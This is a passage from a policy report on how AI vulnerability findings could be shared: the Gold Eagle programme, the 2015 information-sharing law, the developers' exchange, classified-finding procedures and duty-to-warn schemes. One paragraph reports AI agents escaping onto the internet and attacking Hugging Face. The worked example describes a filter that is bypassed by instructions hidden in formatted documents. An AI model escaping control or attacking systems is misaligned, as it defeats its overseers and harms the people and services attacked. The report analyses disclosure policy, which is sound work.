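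Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive in August doubted Gold Eagle could do everything the order requires. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, said CERT/CC lacked the analysts for a programme of this size and that, without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target". Alex Stamos, security chief of the software firm Corridor, thought the private sector was already doing the job well and that the government should rebuild CISA instead.

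In November, intruders got into some systems at FinCEN, a Treasury bureau that collects reports of suspicious payments, according to IBTimes UK's *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems* (2026). Nobody has linked the breach to Gold Eagle, and VINCE runs elsewhere, so the breach shows only that the Treasury, the leading department, has had trouble protecting its own systems.

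Experts were more positive about the last part of the process. Government knows which flaws spies and criminals are likely to use, and can tell a power company what to do when it can't install a patch. But Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix flaws (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). A hospital with no spare engineers would gain little from faster warnings.

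### The law that protects companies that share

A company that reports flaws could face lawsuits over what it reveals, and competitors that exchange technical information could face antitrust claims. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces both risks. It also keeps shared information out of freedom-of-information releases, preserves trade-secret protection and lets agencies use the information only for cybersecurity, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). The government cited the same law when it refused to release its framework for testing AI models.

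The act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that the February 2026 renewal was retroactive. The act was due to lapse again on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended it that month in a stopgap budget. It now runs to 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

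The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, but in July the Senate failed to start debate on its version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a long extension because he wants changes related to free speech, Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports. In early December, negotiators were discussing another stopgap budget, which would run into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). It is unclear whether that budget would also renew the act.

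A White House official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the act. The legal briefing *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) suggests that companies could write some protections into the terms of participation instead. But a contract with the government can't stop an outsider from suing.

Even while the act is in force, it has two gaps that matter for AI. It covers only information about cyber threats, so a finding that a model helps amateurs make a pathogen would not qualify. It also does not override existing or future contracts between private parties. If the evaluator in the earlier example sent Alder's fault to Gold Eagle without permission, Alder could still sue the evaluator for breach of the NDA.

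### The developers' own exchange

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. All its members at the time signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models and safeguards, and ways to exploit them;
- threats, such as attempts to misuse or gain unauthorised access to a model;
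- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

This scope is wider than Gold Eagle's because it includes dangerous abilities as well as flaws. Members submit information, which other members can check against their own models. The public and customers have no right to any of it. Confidentiality protects the submitter, which probably makes companies more willing to share, as the economic models predict. But xAI and DeepSeek did not sign, and evaluators can't use the exchange to get around their NDAs.

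There are no public figures on how often members share, so the exchange is hard to judge, but the 2026 break-ins offer some evidence. OpenAI's agents escaped onto the internet before they attacked Hugging Face, but Anthropic started searching its records only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. Perhaps OpenAI never reported the first escape to the other members, or reported it in terms that gave them no reason to search. Either way, the agreement did not visibly speed up the discovery of Anthropic's break-ins.

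Competition law limits what members can do with the information. US law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Telling rivals that a filter is broken should be fairly safe, especially while the 2015 act's antitrust exemption applies. Sharing prices or release plans would be much riskier. A joint promise to delay new models until everyone has repaired the fault would also be much riskier, since a court could see it as an agreement to restrict supply.

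An agreement among developers to pause together may violate antitrust law even if its motive is safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Each developer can still decide on its own to delay its model after hearing about a fault. Developers that want to pause together would be wise to ask Congress for an exemption, or at least ask the antitrust authorities for their view first.

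### Warnings from classified findings

An agency can warn people about a classified finding by writing a second version without the secret parts. Intelligence agencies call this a tearline, because the text below a line in the report may go to a wider audience. A tearline about the fault in Alder's model could advise all users of the filter library to test it with instructions hidden in unusually formatted documents. Cedar could act on this without learning that the agency had tested Alder's model.

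Agencies know how to write such warnings, but they usually don't have to. One exception is a 2015 directive that requires American intelligence agencies to warn people of threats to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them. Officials can waive this duty if the warning would endanger sources or methods. A similar duty for AI findings would give hospitals some protection, but the directive covers only deliberate violence, and no agency has tried to extend it to faults in AI models.

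The US government also has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal software flaws that its own hackers could use. The White House published the rules of this **Vulnerabilities Equities Process** in 2017:

1. An agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret.
2. The secretariat notifies the other participating agencies, which normally have five business days to respond.
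3. If they disagree, a board weighs the benefits of spying and law enforcement against the danger to people who use the product. It votes if it can't reach a consensus.
4. After a decision to disclose, an agency tells the maker, normally within seven business days.
5. The board reconsiders each secret flaw every year.

The government said it disclosed 39 flaws through this process in 2023. It had reviewed ten of them in earlier years, so repeated reviews do lead to some disclosures. The number of flaws it withheld is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether 39 is a large share.

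The process also has an exception for restrictions from private partners, including NDAs. An agency that tests an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement could therefore be unable to disclose a flaw even if every official wanted to. A version of the process for AI tests, which is so far untested, would require early-access agreements without such restrictions. It would also have to cover dangerous capabilities, since the existing process covers only flaws.

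**Cleared overseers** outside the agency could check whether its secrecy is justified. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board does this for surveillance. Its members can read classified files and publish their conclusions. In 2014, it reported finding no case involving a threat to the United States in which the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Readers learned whether the programme worked while the operational details stayed secret.

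An AI board comparable to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could report whether an agency was withholding a finding that hospitals needed, but its independence would be fragile. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the privacy board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. No such board is known to oversee the classified AI tests.

### A duty to warn that no client can waive

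Under a duty-to-warn clause, an evaluator would have to report a serious danger if the developer did not deal with it by a deadline. The parties to a contract can agree to delete a clause, so the duty would have to come from a law, or from a standards body that withdrew its approval from any evaluator that agreed to remove it.

Financial auditing provides a model. In 1995, Congress gave auditors of listed American companies a similar duty. An auditor that discovers a serious illegal act must first tell the company. If management does nothing, the auditor reports to the board, which has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must do so, even if the auditor resigns. The law protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what the report says.

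An AI version could copy this sequence and the legal protection. It would also need to define "serious", because an evaluator has no equivalent of an illegal act to point to. Auditors filed only a few dozen such reports in the first years of the law, perhaps because companies usually acted before the deadline, or because auditors avoided a step that would anger their clients.

If evaluators had a duty to warn others about dangerous findings, developers could respond by showing them less. Something similar may have happened in psychotherapy. In the 1976 Tarasoff case, California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten, and many states adopted similar rules. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared states over time and estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by about 5%, though the figure is uncertain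 because such a comparison can miss other differences between states. One explanation is that patients became less honest or that therapists avoided dangerous patients.

A government can require a developer to admit evaluators, but it can't make a patient confide in a therapist. A duty to warn is therefore much safer when combined with compulsory access, as Illinois will require for its auditors, than on its own. Such a duty is untested for AI evaluators.

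### Common funding and a neutral recipient

The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors is the main evidence for assigning evaluators to developers and paying the evaluators from a common fund. In 2010, the US Senate backed a similar scheme for credit-rating agencies, voting 64 to 35 for Al Franken's proposal to have a board assign an agency to rate each new complex financial product. The final law replaced the assignments with a study, and the SEC never introduced assignments. Ratings firms and their clients both stood to lose from the scheme, and AI developers and their favourite evaluators may object to an AI version for the same reason.

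Money is probably a smaller obstacle. A 0.1% levy on the revenue of six developers, each with revenue of $20 billion a year, would raise $120 million a year. The full design is untested for AI. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund already pools more than $10 million from companies and charities, but it pays for research and doesn't assign evaluators to models.

A neutral body could also receive reports, remove the names and pass on the lessons, as NASA does for aviation. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed a related scheme in 2024. It would require companies to report serious incidents, allow voluntary reports of near misses, and accept reports from the public.

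With so few developers, a published warning could reveal who reported the fault. The body could wait until three companies had reported the same fault before publishing anything, but that would delay the warning and might prevent it altogether. In the earlier example, only Alder and Birch know of the fault, so under this rule Cedar would get no warning. A neutral recipient for AI reports is also untested in this form, and an evaluator bound by an NDA could report to it only if a law or the contract allowed it.

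### One fault, three designs

Suppose the evaluator finds the faulty filter in Alder's and Birch's models under NDAs that cover all findings. Alder and Birch belong to a developers' exchange, but Cedar does not. The hospital knows it uses Alder's model but has never heard of the filter library. For the table, suppose also that Alder takes ten days to decide whether to share the finding, that a duty to warn starts after 14 days without a repair, and that a neutral body needs another week to check the report.

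| Design | Speed | Coverage | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure with a 45-day deadline | The library's authors hear on day 10 and the public by day 55 | Everyone, but nobody if Alder and Birch refuse | Moderate, because a central database holds the details before a fix exists |
| Developers' exchange | Birch hears on day 10 | Members only, so neither Cedar nor the hospital | Low, because few people receive the report |
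| Duty to warn through a neutral body | Cedar and the library's authors hear on day 21 | All known users of the library, whatever Alder wants | Moderate, because more people know, although the warning can omit the method |

The exchange has the lowest risk of leaks but helps outsiders the least. Coordinated disclosure reaches the most people, but under an NDA it requires a client's consent. If Alder agrees, the library's authors can start on a repair 11 days sooner than under the duty to warn. If both clients refuse, only the duty to warn gets the information out. If an agency had classified the finding, all three designs would have to wait until the agency approved an unclassified version.

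The duty to warn also has a flaw in this example, because a warning without names would prompt Cedar to test its filter but wouldn't help the hospital, which doesn't know that Alder's model contains the library. The neutral body would have to tell the hospital in confidence that Alder's model is affected, or make Alder do so. Alder would lose some of its anonymity, but the hospital could disconnect the model from its patient records until the repair was ready.
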